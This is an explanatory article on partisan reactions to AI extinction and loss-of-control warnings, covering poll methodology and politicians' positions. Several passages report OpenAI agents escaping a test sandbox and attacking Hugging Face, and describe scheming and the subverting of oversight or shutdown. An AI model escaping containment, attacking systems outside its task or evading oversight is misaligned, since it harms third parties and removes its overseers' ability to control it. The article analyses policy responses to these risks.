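# How Republicans and Democrats receive warnings that AI could cause extinction or escape human control

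## The warnings, and what surveys about them measure

Since 2023, many of the scientists who developed modern artificial intelligence (AI), and the heads of several companies that sell it, have warned that the technology could kill everyone or escape human control. Surveys from 2023 show little or no difference between Republican and Democratic voters in the United States, but by autumn 2026 Democrats were more worried. In both parties, some politicians have repeated the warnings and others have called them hype, science fiction or a sales pitch. Most evidence about voters' views comes from polls, which are easy to misread on this subject. In September and October 2026 alone, pollsters published figures of 33%, 63% and 73% for what sounded like the same fear.

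### The statement and the pause letter

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It reads in part: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signers put that risk in a class with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, also signed. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed by the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

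The organisers kept the sentence short on purpose. They thought experts found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks, and they wanted to show how many took those risks seriously. So it contains no remedy, date or probability. A signer could think extinction very unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it.

Two months earlier, another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had made a much more specific request. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter gave broader grounds, including propaganda, the automation of jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", and also asked for new regulators, audits and liability rules. Bengio signed this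 letter too, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from the Quebec institute he founded. So did Elon Musk, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. But agreeing with the sentence did not commit anyone to the pause. Amodei, who signed the sentence, has since written that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

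### The events of 2026

In July 2026 roughly 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over six days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) attributes the count to the research institute METR. The agents had broken out of the test environment while taking a hacking test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked AI companies to slow down, give independent evaluators access, and coordinate with one another and with governments. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown, as Boston 25 News reported in *Divisions emerge in the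 tech industry*.

### Extinction and loss of control

The warnings come in two framings that are easy to confuse. The extinction framing is that AI could kill all or nearly all people, for example by designing and releasing a pathogen that nobody survives, whether on its own or on a terrorist's orders. The loss-of-control framing is that AI could act against its makers' wishes and resist correction, whether or not everyone dies. Amodei's essay describes a loss-of-control disaster that most people would survive. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

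In July 2026, AI company employees warned about losing control of AI in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures. They wrote of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" but did not mention extinction. They were referring to the automation of AI research, through which companies might develop superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work.

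Critics often respond to only one of the two framings. Huang told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026). He may well be right, but that would not rule out Amodei's botnet.

Pollsters have mostly used the extinction framing. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from 30 September, is a partial exception. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. So a person who tells a pollster that AI threatens human survival may be thinking of people using AI to do harm, which is quite different from what Amodei fears.

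### Four things a poll can ask about

Credibility is how likely a person thinks the catastrophe is. Concern is how worried they say they are. Policy preference is what they want companies or governments to do about it, and salience is how high it ranks among the issues that decide their vote. These four measures can differ greatly within the same group of people.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and found that their apparent concern about AI varied widely with the question asked. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. 51% supported a pause on some AI research, but 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's effects in their daily lives. When respondents had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and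 42% picked nuclear war. These answers are compatible, since someone may want a pause because of jobs, or as a precaution against an outcome they consider improbable but very bad. Daily worry was more closely associated with a general expectation that AI would do more harm than good than with belief in extinction.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey that measured salience more directly. It polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Of these, 27% called human extinction from AI likely, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who called it likely.

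Support for AI policies depends heavily on which policy the pollster names. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When asked to choose a speed of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Any of these figures could support the claim that Americans back action on AI, but the policies involve quite different amounts of action.

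### How the wording moves the numbers

Much of the difference between 33%, 63% and 73% comes from where the pollster sets the threshold. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico in mid-September 2026. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added the three together and reported that 63% say AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams repeated that claim in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Without the respondents who saw a moderate risk, the figure would have been 37%.

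A month later, 33% of respondents to an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll saw a "high risk" of human extinction, The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The better comparison is with the earlier 37%, which suggests no change in belief, whereas comparing it with the headline 63% would suggest a collapse. The 73% comes from Quinnipiac and counts everyone "very" or "somewhat" concerned that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, a description that someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could accept. The share who were very concerned was 38%.

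Answers also depend on whether the question sets a time limit. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of American adult citizens thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. That is twice the Rethink Priorities figure for 50 years and nearly five times its figure for 10 years. YouGov set no time limit, though the answer scales also differed a little.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous. YouGov asked "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility" that AI will end the human race, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities objected that people could take this as a question about how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. The ambiguity is hard to see in the AI results, since YouGov's figures for concern and likelihood were almost equal. It is plain in the same poll's results for an act of God, which 62% of respondents thought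 was a likely end for humanity but only 42% were concerned about, presumably because some believers expect the end of the world without dreading it.

Naming a threat also seems to raise concern. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without giving a cause, 43% were concerned, compared with 46% when it asked about AI causing it. If people were adding up risks, the first figure would be at least as high as the second, because the general question also covers extinction caused by AI. A poll with a single question about AI therefore probably overstates how much concern people would express unprompted.

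Question order, on the other hand, made little difference. YouGov's first poll that April asked about extinction after mentioning the "profound risks" cited in the pause letter, and critics objected. YouGov then removed the mention, moved the pause question to the end and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Concern about extinction stayed at 46%.

### Who answers, and how pollsters sort them

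For a probability panel, the pollster picks households at random, usually from a list of addresses, and invites them to join. Every household has a known chance of selection. Ipsos used this kind of panel for the ABC News poll. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who sign up online, often for small payments, and the pollster selects and weights them to resemble the population. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and Rethink Priorities drew its respondents from another online pool, Prolific.

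Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster weights on. YouGov weighted its 2023 poll on age, education, race, past vote and similar traits, but not on AI use. Among people who used AI tools at least somewhat often, 63% were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If people who join online panels use AI more than the general public does, an opt-in poll will overstate national concern. The gap between the parties should be less distorted, provided the overstatement is about the same size in each party.

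Pollsters also differ over who counts as a Republican or a Democrat. Many independents say they lean towards one party when asked, and some pollsters group these "leaners" with that party. In a February poll, AP-NORC (2026) counted 378 Republicans and 541 Democrats, including leaners, which left only 214 people in neither group. The ABC News poll reported independents as a separate group. Since leaners may hold milder views than people who identify with the party outright, the two methods can produce different partisan gaps from the same answers.

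Other pollsters do not sort people by party. YouGov, in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, compared liberals with conservatives. That comparison leaves out moderates, who belong to both parties, so it will tend to show a wider gap than a comparison of Democrats with Republicans. Politico sorted people by their 2024 vote, which leaves out people who did not vote. On whether to pause AI development, 22% of Politico's whole sample did not know, compared with 16% on the right and 13% on the left, so the remainder must have been far less certain than either group.

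### The margin of error on a gap

The margin of error that a pollster prints on the front page applies to one percentage in the whole sample. A party gap, meaning the Democratic percentage minus the Republican one, has a larger margin, because it is the difference between two estimates and each rests on only part of the sample. For simple random samples the 95% margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p_D(1-p_D)}{n_D} + \frac{p_R(1-p_R)}{n_R}}$$

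where $p_D$ and $p_R$ are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give an answer, written as decimals, and $n_D$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of people in each group.

In an invented poll of 500 people from each party, 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans are worried. The margin of error on the gap is 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/500 + 0.40 × 0.60/500) ≈ 0.061, or about 6 points. The true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from Republicans being 1 point more worried to Democrats being 11 points more worried, so the 5-point gap may be noise. Bringing the margin down to 5 points would take about 750 people from each party.

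Real polls have larger margins of error than this, because weighting makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability-panel survey of 1,330 adults, had a design effect of 1.68. Margins grow by the square root of the design effect, here about 1.3, so the invented poll's margin would rise from 6 points to nearly 8. AP-NORC gave margins of 6.4 points for its Republicans and 6.1 for its Democrats. The margin on the gap between the parties in that poll is the square root of the sum of their squares, or almost 9 points.

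The margin of error on a difference between groups also matters when parts of one sample hear different versions of a question. In 2023 YouGov worded its question about a six-month pause three ways. Support was 57% with no arguments given, 61% when the question cited the technology leaders' fears and 60% when it cited their critics too. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But it put each version to only about 330 people, so the margin of error on the difference between any two versions was about 7.5 points, and the poll could easily have missed a real effect of 4 or 5 points.

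Claims that the parties have moved apart need even more care, because a change over time is a difference between two gaps. If each gap has a margin of error of 6 points, the change from one poll to the next has a margin of nearly 9. These margins cover only sampling error. The April Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos (2026) survey notes that polls also differ for other reasons, and a larger sample does not fix an ambiguous question.

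## Republicans who reject the warnings

The Republicans who lead the federal government mostly reject the warnings. President Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have attacked the warnings' credibility, while Vice President JD Vance has focused more on the drawbacks of acting on them. They argue that the scenarios are speculative, that earlier fears did not come true, and that slowing down would certainly have drawbacks but might not help. Trump and Vance also say the United States is in a race with China, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026).

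### The cost of slowing down

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vance argued that restricting AI would sacrifice its benefits. He told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said that people who meet to discuss a new technology are often too averse to risk, and that AI calls for the opposite attitude. Restricting it now, he said, would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

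As evidence, he cited the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He said that smaller firms must pay endless compliance costs or risk massive fines, and that some firms have blocked European users. Such harms show up soon after a law takes effect, but nobody can point to a disaster that a precaution prevented.

In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the free-market think tank R Street praised Vance's speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, under which regulators restrict a technology until its makers show that it is safe. R Street favours "permissionless innovation", which lets developers release products without prior approval and leaves governments to deal with harms as they appear. That approach is reasonable for harms that can be repaired, but it would not work for extinction, if that is a real possibility, because nobody would be left to repair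 the damage.

Vance acknowledged some concerns about AI safety, saying near the end of the speech that they did not all "go out the window". He compared AI to a sabre he had held that once belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". The comparison fits the danger of people misusing AI, but it fits loss of control poorly, because a sabre cannot act on its own.

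Trump has claimed larger benefits, writing in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* that AI and data centres will drive more economic development than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet. If he is even roughly right, delaying AI would be very expensive.

The strength of this argument depends on the disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that a slowdown costs $100 billion and that a disaster like the botnet Amodei described would do $500 billion of damage. The slowdown then pays for itself only if it lowers the probability of the disaster by at least 100/500, or 20 percentage points, which is a lot to expect of any policy. But if the disaster would kill everyone, the loss is so large that a reduction of far less than one point would justify the same expense. So the argument from cost is quite strong when most people would survive the disaster, but someone who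 opposes a slowdown meant to prevent extinction also has to argue that the risk is negligible or that a slowdown would not reduce it.

The cost is also less certain than Vance suggested. Stocks slipped on 14 September 2026 after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for restraint, which suggests that investors expected a slowdown to be costly. But companies sometimes delay products voluntarily, and a fair estimate of what regulation costs would leave out delays they would have chosen anyway. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns on 28 September, according to a BBC report cited in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

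### The hoax charge

Trump attacked the credibility of the warnings in the days after Amodei's essay. On 13 September, in Ireland, he called people who want to slow AI down a negative force, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). The next day he published six posts about AI on Truth Social, his social network. In one he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and likened it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In another, which the news agency AFP quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and ridiculed the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities".

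Most of this is assertion, but in one post Trump argued from track records, writing that the people who say AI will destroy the world are "the same people" who had said climate change would. He returned to the point on 21 September, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

Johnson gave a clearer version on 15 September, when reporters asked him about the word "hoax". He said people had "seen this movie before", in which someone creates a catastrophe, the media and social media get worked up, and everybody says we will be dead in 10 years. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes his explanation of what Trump meant: "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years. That's a hoax."

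Johnson's argument has some merit. Forecasters who are repeatedly wrong deserve less trust, and people do make warnings like the one he rejected. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had said that AI could "kill humanity by the end of the decade", Hindustan Times reported. But Coxon said only that this could happen. Johnson's denial that everyone will be dead in 10 years doesn't contradict that, since someone who puts the chance at 5% would also deny that it will happen.

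Trump's comparison with climate change is weaker. The best-known warnings about AI come from computer scientists and the heads of AI companies, so he is mostly wrong to attribute them to "the same people" who warned about climate change. RTL Today noted that he has dismissed climate change despite scientific evidence, which makes climate change a poor example of a false alarm.

A record of failed extinction forecasts is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The record is more useful for judging forecasts of the smaller disasters that forecasters expect before extinction, since people would survive to count them.

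Trump also combined two complaints in his posts, attacking in one sentence people who say that AI will destroy the world and people who say that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood. The complaint about data centres is much more immediate. In a Marist poll for NPR and PBS, 65% of registered voters opposed building data centres in their area, MercoPress reported, and a person can oppose one without any opinion on extinction. With midterm elections due in November, Trump had a political reason to dismiss both complaints, though he could still be right about either.

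### What the attack on Hugging Face bears on

Of the objections to the warnings, the July attack by OpenAI's agents most weakens the claim that the scenarios are speculative. The agents escaped, coordinated with one another and attacked a target outside the test. This was a limited loss of control, and it happened to a real company. Trump and Johnson did not address the attack in these remarks. Like Huang, they responded only to the warnings of extinction, with the marching robots and 10-year deadline.

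The attack also counts against Trump's claim about who can keep AI safe. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted the post as Trump's third rebuff to calls for regulation in three days. In a more serious version of the claim, Trump said the federal government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. He also said that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

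That version has some basis. The Korea Times reported that the administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models and that the Pentagon had tried to label the company's models a security risk. But Trump was already president in July, and the agents still attacked Hugging Face for six days. Officials can use their powers in time only if they know what a company's models are doing. The boast about Anthropic is also in tension with the hoax charge, because it implies that an AI company was doing something dangerous enough to stop, though Trump may have had a different danger in mind.

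The attack leaves other parts of the Republican case intact. It is weak evidence that AI could cause extinction, since hacking one company is very far from killing everyone. It has no bearing on how much a slowdown would reduce economic growth. It also doesn't show that a slowdown would have helped. The agents escaped during a hacking test, and OpenAI might have prevented the attack by sealing the test environment better, while developing its models at the same speed.

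So a Republican could accept every reported fact about the attack, ask for better controls, and still oppose slowing down. Vance came close to this position on 14 September. He told reporters, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything," but also said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly. He said the companies' requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", although Trump wrote the same day that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies.

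### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after the hoax posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page safety agreement, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, including Amodei. The accord is close to the position Vance had outlined, though it looks like a reversal.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduced most of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers of checks:

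- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, meaning whether they behave as their makers intend, with attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

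By signing, Trump conceded more than his posts suggest. The first layer requires companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a description that fits what happened to Hugging Face. He also agreed that outsiders should check the companies' work, that these checks are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", and that it may make sense, over time, to turn them into laws or regulations.

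He did not concede that AI could kill everyone, and nothing in the four layers requires a company to slow down or stop at any level of danger. The agreement has no legal force either. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* pointed out that it imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and does not say who the auditors will be or what they must test. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could "define what counts as safety". Asked why the rules were not tougher, Trump replied that the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

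The agreement was less sudden than it looked. Trump had revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight when he returned to office, but he issued a fuller one in June 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House brought the leading AI companies together on 4 August to end confusion about the regulation of frontier models, the most capable ones. The administration was therefore working on oversight before, during and after the week Trump called the danger a hoax. Its actions are a better guide to its policy than his posts, though far more voters will have seen the posts.

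People close to the accord interpreted its political meaning differently. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read this as a claim that the job was done, and contrasted it with Amodei's remark that the agreement was only "a start". Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology.

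He also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. The previous week he had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Many of the warnings are about superintelligence as the industry usually uses the term, but Trump uses it to praise products already on sale. A Republican voter who followed the day's events would have heard that AI is extremely powerful and that its makers are keeping it under control, but very little about why some of them fear it.

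Trust in the makers is the weakest part of the arrangement. Basu noted that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people doing part of the work the second layer requires, and their superiors did not listen. An outside auditor and a board committee might have done better if they were willing to contradict management.

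Trump said he was considering a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A committee with the power to block a release would go well beyond anything in the accord, and would be hard to reconcile with the claim that a smart president is a sufficient guardrail.

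## Republicans who accept the warnings

A smaller group of Republicans takes the warnings seriously. Its most prominent member, Steve Bannon, holds no office. He advised Trump in the White House during Trump's first term and now hosts *War Room*, a podcast for Trump's MAGA (Make America Great Again) movement. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has included loss of control in a bill, and a few other Republicans spoke of catastrophe in September 2026. These Republicans agree that the AI companies need to be restrained but disagree about how likely catastrophe is.

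### The case against the builders

On *War Room* in June 2025, Bannon agreed with AI industry leaders that the technology would bring the most radical change in human history, but he objected to their being in charge of it. He called them "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", naming Amodei, Musk and Altman, and "the most irresponsible people". He said they wanted money, power and eternal life, the last because they did not share the beliefs of the "Judeo-Christian West". "It must be stopped," he concluded, in remarks that Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reported. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret* reported that he has also called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind".

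This argument is about accountability. The people building AI admit that their work may kill everyone, nobody elected them, and conservatives already have reasons to distrust them.

AI safety researchers base their warnings on how AI systems behave or might come to behave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reported that he also said current models pose relatively little risk. He is worried about future superintelligent systems that can improve themselves. The character of the executives matters much less to this argument, because a system that pursued goals they had not intended would put everyone in the same danger even if they were admirable people.

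Different developments would reassure Bannon and Hubinger. If tests proved that the most capable models do what their makers intend, Hubinger would have much less to fear, but Bannon might have more, because an obedient superintelligence would add to the power of people he distrusts. Having elected officials take over the laboratories would address much of Bannon's complaint but very little of Hubinger's.

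Bannon's version is weakened by its reliance on the word of people he calls liars. Before the September 2026 assembly described below, he said that "the Oligarchs" were finally admitting "they've lied from the beginning about the dangers" (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*). Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction sentence in 2023, so the charge that they hid the danger is mostly wrong. A fairer complaint is that they described the danger and kept building. Relying on their testimony is not unreasonable in itself, because an admission that hurts the person making it is usually credible, but people dispute whether these admissions hurt the companies.

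### From a ban to mandatory testing

In October 2025 Bannon signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute that called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause in the institute's 2023 letter, the ban had no end date, but it covered only superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* named two other conservative signers, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was an early adviser to Trump. Transformer took Moore's signature as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right, though a few leaders' signatures are weak evidence of how many churchgoers agree. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*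 (2025) noted growing unease about AI among some of Trump's ardent supporters.

By May 2026 Bannon was asking for something milder. He and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed an open letter to the president, organised by the conservative group Humans First. It requested an executive order requiring companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing and approval before release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reported that the signers compared AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. They warned about threats to infrastructure, finance, elections and biosecurity. They also again raised accountability, objecting to "unelected elites" who "experiment on the public", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump*.

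The October statement would stop anyone from building superintelligence until its conditions were met, while the May letter would let a company build it and require government approval only for its release. Signers who believe superintelligence might escape during development should find the letter inadequate, because testing before release would come too late. They may have asked Trump for what they thought he might grant.

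He granted less. Later in May he dropped a planned order that relied on voluntary controls. In June he signed one under which developers voluntarily share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release. The Standard reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

### Hawley's bill

Hawley's bill is much closer to the researchers' argument. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress on 29 September 2025. Any company that trains an AI system with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, it would also have to hand over its code, training data and model weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds. A company that refused, or released a model without taking part,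 would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss-of-control scenarios and "scheming behavior". Scheming means deceiving a system's designers or operators, for example by hiding what the system can do. The definition of loss of control covers a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" or pursues goals its designers did not intend. It also covers one that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which is broad enough to include a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English. Officials would therefore learn little about catastrophe from a count of such incidents unless they also graded them by severity.

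Under the bill, officials would help Congress determine whether AI could escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity". If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, they would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, published an article on its website, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), that welcomed the bill as "an exciting step toward preventing catastrophic and existential risks" and mentioned only small flaws.

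Two other limits look more serious. The bill sets no pass mark, so a company that took part and did badly could still release its model, at least until Congress passed another law. The prohibition also applies only when a company gives outsiders access. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, so a ban on release would probably not have stopped them, although earlier government testing might have revealed the danger.

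In public, Hawley gave more familiar reasons for the bill. According to FedScoop, he said Congress must not put AI ahead of "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections."

Hawley was still undecided about extinction a year later. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that he did not know whether AI was an existential threat, and complained of "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* described his new proposal, which would make companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. It would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Hawley answered "no, no, no" to requests from AI executives for an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules.

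Hawley's bill is consistent with being undecided about extinction, since it would pay for research that an undecided person would want. He favours strict rules without claiming that extinction is likely, so his policy preference doesn't show how credible he finds that warning. He accepts that companies may lose control of their AI agents, and treats this as a product defect.

Liability is well suited to the failures he described, such as an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. It could even deter something like Amodei's botnet. Some investors think Anthropic could be worth $2 trillion when it goes public, so on paper the company could pay for the damage. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so liability deters no more strongly once the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely would want the government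 to intervene earlier.

### Other Republicans in Congress

The warnings reached more Republicans on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced he had left Anthropic. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, but only a handful were Republicans, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas came closest to endorsing the extinction warning. On the television programme *The View*, he described AI as a "catastrophic risk" and called Coxon's posts "highly concerning". He recalled asking Musk for the odds that AI destroys humanity and hearing "10-20%". His reaction was "holy crap". Like Bannon, Cruz was relying on what an AI developer had told him, and he did not say whether he accepted the figure.

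John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has also spoken of "catastrophic risks" from AI. He told Reuters in July that a bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would address them, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. The phrase could equally refer to extinction or a large cyberattack, so a senator can use it without taking a side on whether AI could cause extinction.

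In the House, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session on AI and "what the future of the U.S. looks like". Nathaniel Moran of Texas wrote more cautiously that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. Yet he had joined Ted Lieu in introducing a bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch", a way for a person to shut an AI system down. Because such a switch makes sense mainly as a precaution against loss of control, his sponsorship suggests that he takes that danger more seriously than his statement indicates.

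### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September, a day after Trump called the danger a hoax, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised the event. Nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

The institute had been building this coalition since January, when it brought about 90 political and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. They did not know who else was coming until they arrived, and the organisers kept industry representatives out, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which drew on a report in The Verge. The meeting produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles under which humans stay in charge of AI and companies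 are responsible for its effects. Bannon, Beck and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed it.

The announced speakers for September included Coxon, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Democratic congressman Greg Casar, teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals. The audience also included parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Many of these people had other reasons to oppose the AI companies, so their attendance is only weak evidence that they believe the warnings about extinction or loss of control.

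Sanders spoke about AI surpassing human intelligence and escaping control, and promised a bill to ban superintelligence. "We're not doomers," Bannon said. "But we aren't gonna give these guys carte blanche." He had talked of horsemen and the apocalypse a year earlier, so he was probably rejecting the label "doomer" more than the fear behind it. Both men attacked the wealth and power of the technology companies.

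Sanders and Bannon disagreed sharply about China. Sanders wanted Trump and President Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI in both countries. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He would stop the flow of chips and technology to China and remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

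Bannon's order of priorities is hard to reconcile with his own warnings. He says American executives have put mankind in jeopardy, but a quarantine of China would leave them free to continue in the meantime. The quarantine might help indirectly by making a slowdown at home easier to defend. Speaker Johnson objects to a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake the United States, and China would take longer to do so without American chips. Sanders's treaty would address the danger in both countries at once, but it would need Beijing's agreement and some way to detect cheating.

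### Offices, bills and audiences

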